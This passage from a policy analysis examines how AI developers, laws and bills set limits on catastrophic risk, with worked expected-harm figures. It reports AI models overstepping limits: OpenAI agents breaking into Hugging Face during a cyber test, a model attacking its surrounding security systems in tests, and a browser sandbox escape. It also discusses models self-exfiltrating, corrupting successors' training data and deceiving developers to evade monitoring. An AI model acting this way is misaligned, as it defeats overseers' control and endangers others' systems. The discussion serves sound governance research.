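OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control over a model. When it decides whether to accept the residual risk, it considers "the scale and probability of harm". That could mean a limit on expected harm or an F-N line, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to either. It forbids release if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" but does not state those levels.

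The numbers in the two companies' triggers mostly measure speed or cost. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, for several months, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's test for whether a model can replace its researchers allows the model to cost up to five times as much as they do. Neither number limits the harm that might follow.

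### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to naming expected harm. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability thresholds using the phrase from the first section about "additional expected harm at severe scale". These thresholds determine when a model needs more protection, not how much risk may remain afterwards. Before releasing a model that has reached one of them, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is down to an acceptable level, but the framework again gives no number for that level.

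Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from a list of scenarios that could end in catastrophe. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing the model. If a model would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, Meta does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. The list has the same weakness as the fixed list of accidents used in nuclear design, because a danger that is not listed does not trigger the rule.

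xAI did publish numerical limits for release. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty. An outsider can check such limits far more easily than a promise to minimise risk. But they measure behaviour in a test, and the same test result could correspond to very different chances of catastrophe. If each restricted question independently had a 1 in 20 chance of an answer, someone who asked 14 of them would have a better than even chance of getting at least one. How much that matters depends on who is asking and what the answer contains.

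### Safeguards for abilities that nobody can rule out

Under a rule-out trigger, a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks a capability. The developer therefore acts as if the model had the highest level of ability that the evidence does not rule out. This makes the trigger a worst-case rule about the model's ability, but it does not limit how much harm could follow.

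An expected-harm calculation can support such a trigger. In the earlier release example, a safeguard costs $0.2 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 if the model has a dangerous ability and zero if it does not. If the model has the ability, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. Let q be the probability that the model has it. The safeguard is worth its cost when

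q × $5 billion > $0.2 billion,

or when q is above 4%. A company that waited until it was more than 50% sure would leave out the safeguard in many cases where it was worth having. However, "cannot rule out" could mean a q of 30% or of 0.1%, and at 0.1% the safeguard would cost 40 times as much as the expected loss it prevents.

In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its policy had previously relied on tests chosen in advance. According to the policy's changelog, the company made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too strict.

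Anthropic first acted on the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called ASL-3. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these safeguards. It applied them because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It had already written the ASL-3 requirements, so it could release Opus 4 without first determining how capable the model was.

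The rule became harder to use as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had done so was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

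This difficulty will probably affect every rule-out trigger. Once no new model is clearly below the threshold, the trigger applies to all of them and no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. Safety then depends on how good the safeguards have to be, which the companies have not quantified.

A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the research threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress may simply continue. But both changes came while its models were becoming more capable in these areas, which weakens the case for setting limits in advance.

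### The Astra decision

OpenAI's model Astra was the first serious test of what a company does when a model reaches the company's highest threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

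On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

The decision was more urgent because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an earlier cyber test. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could cause harm during development, before any customer had access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold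 for longer. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
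- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that it planned to release the model soon. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

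Because of the rule-out trigger, OpenAI brought in stronger safeguards 25 days before it was confident that the model needed them. The framework is stricter about Critical models, however. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. On August 18 it was still promising to revise the framework. Anthropic had written its ASL-3 standard before needing it, whereas OpenAI had to work out many of its requirements while the model was in development.

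OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards mostly compared Astra with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of requests that tried to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

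These are large improvements, and OpenAI added further safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse and monitoring that can stop the model. But none of the figures measures the probability of severe harm. To show that Astra met a limit of, for example, 1 in 10,000, OpenAI would also have had to estimate how many capable attackers would try to misuse the model, how many would get past every safeguard, and how often a successful attack would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A strict worst-case bound would probably have blocked the release, because OpenAI could not rule out all the safeguards failing at once. The decision therefore makes most sense if OpenAI was applying a probability limit, though it has not published the value of p.

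### How Anthropic's Risk Reports state risk

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in publishing an overall assessment of risk, though mostly in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

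METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later agreed that the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company cannot have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic had said that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but in the first full one, published in February 2026, it again concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. If a rating of "very low" has no number, an outside reviewer can criticise the reasoning behind it, as METR did, but cannot show that the true risk exceeds a limit.

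The second report, dated August 14, 2026, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also defined the risk much more precisely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes the definition as the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" that misaligned computations in the covered models would cause. Anthropic therefore set out to assess expected harm, which is an average.

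The report divides misalignment into types and multiplies three terms for each one. In this report's notation, the risk is

R = Σᵢ P(Mᵢ) × E[L | Mᵢ] × uᵢ.

P(Mᵢ) is the probability that misalignment of type i occurs, E[L | Mᵢ] is the average harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and uᵢ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Σᵢ means the sum over all types. The commentary summarises Anthropic's ratings as follows.

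| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and present only in some situations | Low, when combined with harm | Low, when combined with probability | Low |

Without a rating for harm, the "very low" probability does not show that the expected harm is low. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 100,000 and safeguards would prevent half of the harm. If widespread misalignment would otherwise kill 1,000 people, the risk adds 0.005 expected deaths. If it would otherwise kill a billion, the risk adds 5,000.

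The formula also covers only eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic argues separately that the risk from other routes, and from misalignment that someone causes on purpose, is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as correct but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. He also thinks that a company's response to eight dangers chosen in advance is weak evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one.

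Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but Mowshowitz reports that it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. More uncertainty can justify a higher estimate of expected harm if it makes severe outcomes more likely. But a company can also raise a rating as a precaution without changing its best estimate, as an ambiguity-averse regulator would. Since neither rating has a number, readers can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from caution.

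Verbal risk ratings are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low". If the error had been in a numerical limit, such as 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, readers could have seen how large it was.

For novel biological weapons, the August report did contain numbers. Mowshowitz gives the ranges for the three steps to a catastrophe:

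1. Each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19.
2. Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success.
3. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon.

Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. For ten actors, these figures imply the report's overall range of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall well inside that range, so whether the risk exceeded the limit would depend on which estimates Anthropic used.

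The report also puts the expected damage from a 1% annual chance of another event like COVID-19 at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as such an event. At the top of Anthropic's probability range, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would be at least twice as large as in the COVID-19 example. At the bottom, it could be 400 times smaller than that. Anthropic nevertheless summarised the biological risk as low but not negligible.

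Mowshowitz thinks several of the probabilities are too low, and objects that an attempt's chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. To decide whether to release a model, a company needs to know how much the model changes the chance of catastrophe, and it cannot get this from a range for the total risk.

Ratings of residual risk also assume that the safeguards are working. According to The Next Web, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 outside contractors over eleven months without its biological filters, because a label marked the contractors' traffic as internal. The contractors were giving feedback on models, so the chance that any of them was building a weapon was presumably small. But the filters would have prevented none of the harm from those exchanges, and Anthropic did not know this at the time.

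At the end of the report, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit test. In Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits include supporting safety laws, researching alignment, and giving defenders early access to a model with strong hacking abilities. These may be real benefits, but they are not measured in the same unit as the expected harm. Anthropic has therefore defined its rule in terms of expected harm without the calculation that would show whether a model passes. Mowshowitz adds that a company cannot be objective about whether its own work is worth the risk.

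### What has changed since 2024

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, published grades for 12 companies' frameworks. Its researchers drew up 65 criteria from practice in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

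Almost none of the companies had stated their risk tolerance in numbers. SaferAI's criteria give the least credit for a tolerance stated in words, more for a scenario with a numerical probability, and the most for a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability, which is an expected-harm limit. A company with a clear probability limit would therefore get only partial credit, and one with a worst-case bound would get even less, though there are serious arguments for both. SaferAI's low scores are good evidence that the frameworks lacked numbers, but they don't show which form a company should choose. They also predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's newer framework.

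Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies paid more attention to whether a harm was possible than to how likely it was. This is still true of the conditions that trigger safeguards. Anthropic uses the word "plausible", and OpenAI looks for a plausible route to severe harm. Both have also applied safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had a given ability, a practice that, if anything, gives possibility more weight than before.

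That is reasonable for a trigger, because a false alarm usually just leads to an unnecessary safeguard. It would be a poor basis for the final decision, since almost any capable model could contribute to a catastrophe. For that decision, the companies have moved towards judging likelihood. Anthropic's standards for misuse concern whether attackers become more likely to succeed, its latest Risk Report defines misalignment risk as an average, and OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for three kinds of danger.

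The companies have still not said what probability or average harm would stop a release. Anthropic's range for biological weapons shows that a company can publish an estimate despite great uncertainty. If the company also published a limit, outsiders could ask whether the whole range or only its middle had to fall below that limit, and they could object if the limit was raised after a model had exceeded it.

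## Which form laws and codes of practice use

California and New York define how much harm counts as a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. The European Union defines risk by both probability and severity, but leaves each developer to decide and justify how much risk is acceptable. Neither approach sets a complete limit on expected harm, probability or the worst case. One bill in the US Congress comes closer, because under it a model's benefits would be weighed against the probability and size of the harm.

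The table covers rules that governments have already enacted or endorsed.

| Rule | Severity floor | Probability term | Time period | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Significant" effects, without a number | Part of the definition of risk, without a number | None | Above 10^25 training operations, duties to test the model and reduce its risks |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's choice | The developer's estimate, in numbers or words | None | The developer may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
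| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | None | Planning, disclosure and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | The same as California's | None | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |

### The European Union

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying them, but an F-N line and a chart that grades likelihood and severity separately also combine them. The definition excludes only a pure worst-case bound, which ignores probability.

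The Act's main numerical threshold for general-purpose models is 10^25 training operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk broadly means a risk of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

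Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable:

1. The developer estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It may use numbers, ranges or words such as "moderate".
2. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add other measures, including risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities.
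3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that method keeps them acceptable.
4. It adds a safety margin, to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.
5. It goes ahead with development or release only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

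This is stricter than a duty to publish a plan, because a developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to act. But the developer chooses the threshold. Suppose a company decides that a biological risk is acceptable as long as fewer than 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. If its tests might miss half of what the model can do, a safety margin would lower the threshold to 5%. But if the 10% threshold already allowed too high a chance of a pandemic, the 5% threshold might too.

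Two companies could also follow the Code while limiting risk in different ways. One could cap expected deaths, and the other could cap the most pessimistic estimate of a catastrophe's probability. The Commission's AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but it has no EU figure to compare the resulting limit with.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a catastrophe. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the catastrophe must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also happen in one of three ways:

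- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore sets s at 51 victims in the probability limit P(L ≥ s) ≤ p but does not specify p. One developer could treat a risk as material at a 1 in 100 chance and another at 1 in a million, and the definition does not show which is right.

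If the floor applies to the dead and injured combined, as the wording suggests, an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 exceeds it. Ten separate attacks with 40 victims each do not, even though they harm 400 people in total.

The law also excludes risks from information that the public could get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. This makes it a partial limit on marginal risk, because a developer can't exclude a risk on the grounds that a competitor's model provides the same information.

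SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they review their safeguards before release. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. OpenAI's compliance framework, described earlier, uses the law's severity floor.

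The threshold for reporting incidents is much lower. Developers have 15 days to report a loss of control of a model if it injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The second report requires no injury, only a rise in probability, which the law again does not quantify.

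*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's SB 53, defends the law's general approach. It argues that governments could lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to address both risks by letting companies design their own risk management and giving officials ways to check their claims. The report concludes that California's early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape its policy for years. It also calls for stronger independent testing, fuller information about serious incidents and preparation for AI that automates AI research.

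On this view, the missing probability could be a temporary gap that better evidence will help to fill. But without a probability, an official can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and still have no standard for deciding that the remaining risk is too high. The law's review process won't provide that standard either. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk.

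### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. Its June 2025 bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill also had a narrower liability standard, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

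*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating a replacement, which became law on March 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 version and drops the ban. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way.

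The amendment lowered the severity floor from 100 victims to 51, which by itself would make the rule stricter. However, crossing the floor now leads to disclosure, where before it could have stopped a release. How demanding a rule is depends on both its severity floor and what crossing that floor triggers.

New York goes further than California in some respects. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before operating a frontier model there. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, which is easier to follow if the developer makes it lenient.

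### Proposals for a federal rule

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier AI releases based on "unspecified criteria". Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would replace such decisions with written rules. The first is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The second is a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained in October, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The third is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that appeared in November. It would combine hazard levels set by the government, independent examiners, and accountability for military AI.

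| Proposal | Severity floor | Probability term | Time period | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Weighed together with magnitude, without a number | None | Licensed outside bodies look for adequate safeguards at the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft | About the same | "Imminent", without a number | No fixed period | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to block the model |
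| Hazard levels | For federal agencies to decide | None | None | Stronger safeguards at each level |

The FRONTIER Act defines the form of its test more clearly than any of the other rules. Under the Act, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This is a cost-benefit test based on expected harm. In the earlier release example, with $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, the test would allow any probability of catastrophe below 1 in 2,000. At a probability just below that limit, the expected number of deaths would be almost 500.

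The bill requires only that benefits exceed risks, so a developer can comply without buying a worthwhile safeguard. If the chance of catastrophe in the example is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. But if a $0.2 billion safeguard would halve that loss, a full cost-benefit analysis would require it, as would the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

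Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would apply the test. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and officials would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. The department could revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. For rare disasters, that could take a long time to become clear. If each of ten approved models had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe, ten times the limit in the example, there would still be a 95% chance that none of them caused one.

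Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would make the decision. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department. The department would then present its evidence in court. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

TechSpot describes the draft as covering models with the "potential" to cause such harm. Read literally, this is a worst-case test that almost any frontier model could fail. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the risk must also be "imminent". If a judge took this to mean that the disaster itself must be close and likely, the government could not block a model with a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pandemic within five years. If that pandemic would kill a million people, the expected toll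 is 10,000 deaths. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which requires only the risk to be near, not the disaster.

Critics quoted by Tech Times UK complained that Anthropic's draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. A severity floor normally marks where a special rule begins, and does not make smaller harms acceptable. But the complaint has some force here, because the draft would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model, so no agency could stop a model over harms below the floor.

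Under the hazard-level proposal, government agencies rather than developers would define levels of danger and the safeguards for each. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to do this. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards as models were built.

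This scheme is based on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Both depend mainly on how much harm a material could do if it escaped. A laboratory needs the highest protection for certain lethal viruses even if it handles them rarely and carefully. The proposal is therefore closest to a bound on the worst credible outcome, although it sets no maximum harm. Officials would not have to estimate the probability of an attack, but they would still have to decide which outcomes are credible for each model.

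The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, goes further. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

### How courts read "material", "unreasonable" and "acceptable"

American judges have interpreted similar words in other areas of law for decades. Their decisions would not bind a court applying SB 53 or a new federal act, but lawyers would probably cite them.

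"Material" has a well-developed meaning in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered whether a company had misled investors by denying merger talks that might have come to nothing. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company argued that reports of patients losing their sense of smell were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The court disagreed and refused to set a numerical cutoff.

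Under the *Basic* approach, the probability p that SB 53 leaves unspecified would fall as the death toll rose. Suppose a court decided that a 1 in 100 chance of 51 deaths, or 0.51 expected deaths, was just large enough to be material. A chance of about 1 in 2 million would then be material for a disaster that kills a million people, because the expected toll is the same. This gives an F-N line with the same slope as the British one. A court could instead apply "material" to probability alone, in which case a 1 in 2 million chance would probably not count, whatever the death toll.

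"Unreasonable" risk usually leads to a comparison of costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the resulting loss. P × L is expected harm. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the relevant figure is the expected harm it prevents. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the safeguard in the release example prevents more expected loss than it costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. The word has gone from New York's law, but a similar test could return through Congress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care.

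Juries can react badly to a company that makes this calculation openly. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, citing evidence that Ford had weighed human lives against its profits when it put off a cheap design fix. An AI company that records an estimate of 50 expected deaths and then releases the model would create similar evidence. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer calling the risk "low" to giving a number, even when the law would reward a careful estimate.

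The nearest precedents for "acceptable" come from rules on toxic chemicals. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the US Supreme Court required the regulator to find a "significant" risk before tightening its limit. The lead opinion gave two examples. A 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The opinion left the regulator to decide where in the millionfold range between them a risk becomes significant.

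In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide what level of risk was acceptable without considering cost, and could consider cost only when adding a further margin of safety. The agency later adopted a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as its usual upper limit. The FRONTIER Act would reverse this approach for AI, because its definition of "acceptable" includes the benefits from the start.

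### The choice between words and numbers

Legislators have good reasons to leave the probability vague. They avoid relying on estimates that may be unreliable or biased, and a word such as "material" can be reinterpreted in light of new evidence without a new vote. Vague laws are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

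The argument for numerical limits is that, when the rule is enforced, a company can know in advance what it forbids, and two companies that take the same risk are treated the same. Under a vague standard, a company may consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe immaterial when it releases the model, while a jury may consider it obviously material after the disaster. The public also has more reason to know how much risk the rule allows than it does in most areas of regulation, because it bears that risk.

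In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about both sides of this argument. They invited 379 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
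| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
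| Exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block release | 0.00 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted a limit that outsiders could verify, but were much less sure that it should be a number or that it should be binding. These views are hard to reconcile because an outsider can't verify compliance with an unquantified limit that the company may override. The experts said they hesitated over an automatic ban mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

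Participants in the survey supported something close to the British nuclear system, with an upper limit, a lower limit and a duty to reduce risks that fall between them. But the survey is weak evidence about which form to choose, because participants were not asked to compare limits on expected harm, probability and the worst case, or to say whether thresholds were a good idea. It also predates the AI break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some opinions.

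A statute can use a word and let a regulator attach a number to it. In American aviation law, the regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance sets at about 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The Environmental Protection Agency did much the same with "acceptable". An AI regulator could start with a rough figure for "material", publish its reasons and revise the figure as estimates improve. It would also have to state how it handles disagreement between assessors.

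### Who should choose the level

Current state laws largely leave it to AI companies to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and to decide what probability of catastrophe the public should have to accept. The first is a technical question, and developers hold much of the evidence, but the second is a question of values, on which they have no special authority and a large financial stake.

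Pressure is growing for governments, rather than AI companies, to set limits on AI risk. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. The first of the ten gaps it found in British policy was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds.

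In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a dispute over a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, a European court similarly held that public authorities must decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. Scientific advisers could inform that decision but lacked the democratic legitimacy to make it. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a developer assessing its own product, or to an evaluator the developer pays.

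The experts in the survey rejected government control on its own, though far less firmly than they rejected company control. They preferred panels that also include researchers, civil society and the people affected. Such a panel could catch a government that sets a lax limit to help its own industry. But voters can't remove a panel, so it may work best by proposing a figure that a legislature or an accountable regulator then adopts.

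A national legislature has limited authority too. If a Californian company's model helped someone start a pandemic, people could die in every country, and most of them have no vote in California or the United States. Survey participants gave international harmonisation of thresholds an average rating of 1.14. The British committee is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

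## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated and checked

A limit on expected harm or probability works only if a company can estimate the risk and outsiders can check the estimate. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, models and expert judgement as ways to estimate likelihood. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so companies and regulators have to use forecasts, calculations that build up the risk from its parts, and tests of the AI models.

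### What forecasters predict

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people and AI models predict events. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. The models' median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with individual 2050 forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

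Other well-known figures are far higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% in 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave most types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But these forecasts are about different events. The table also includes a smaller disaster that the institute's panel considered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

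| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
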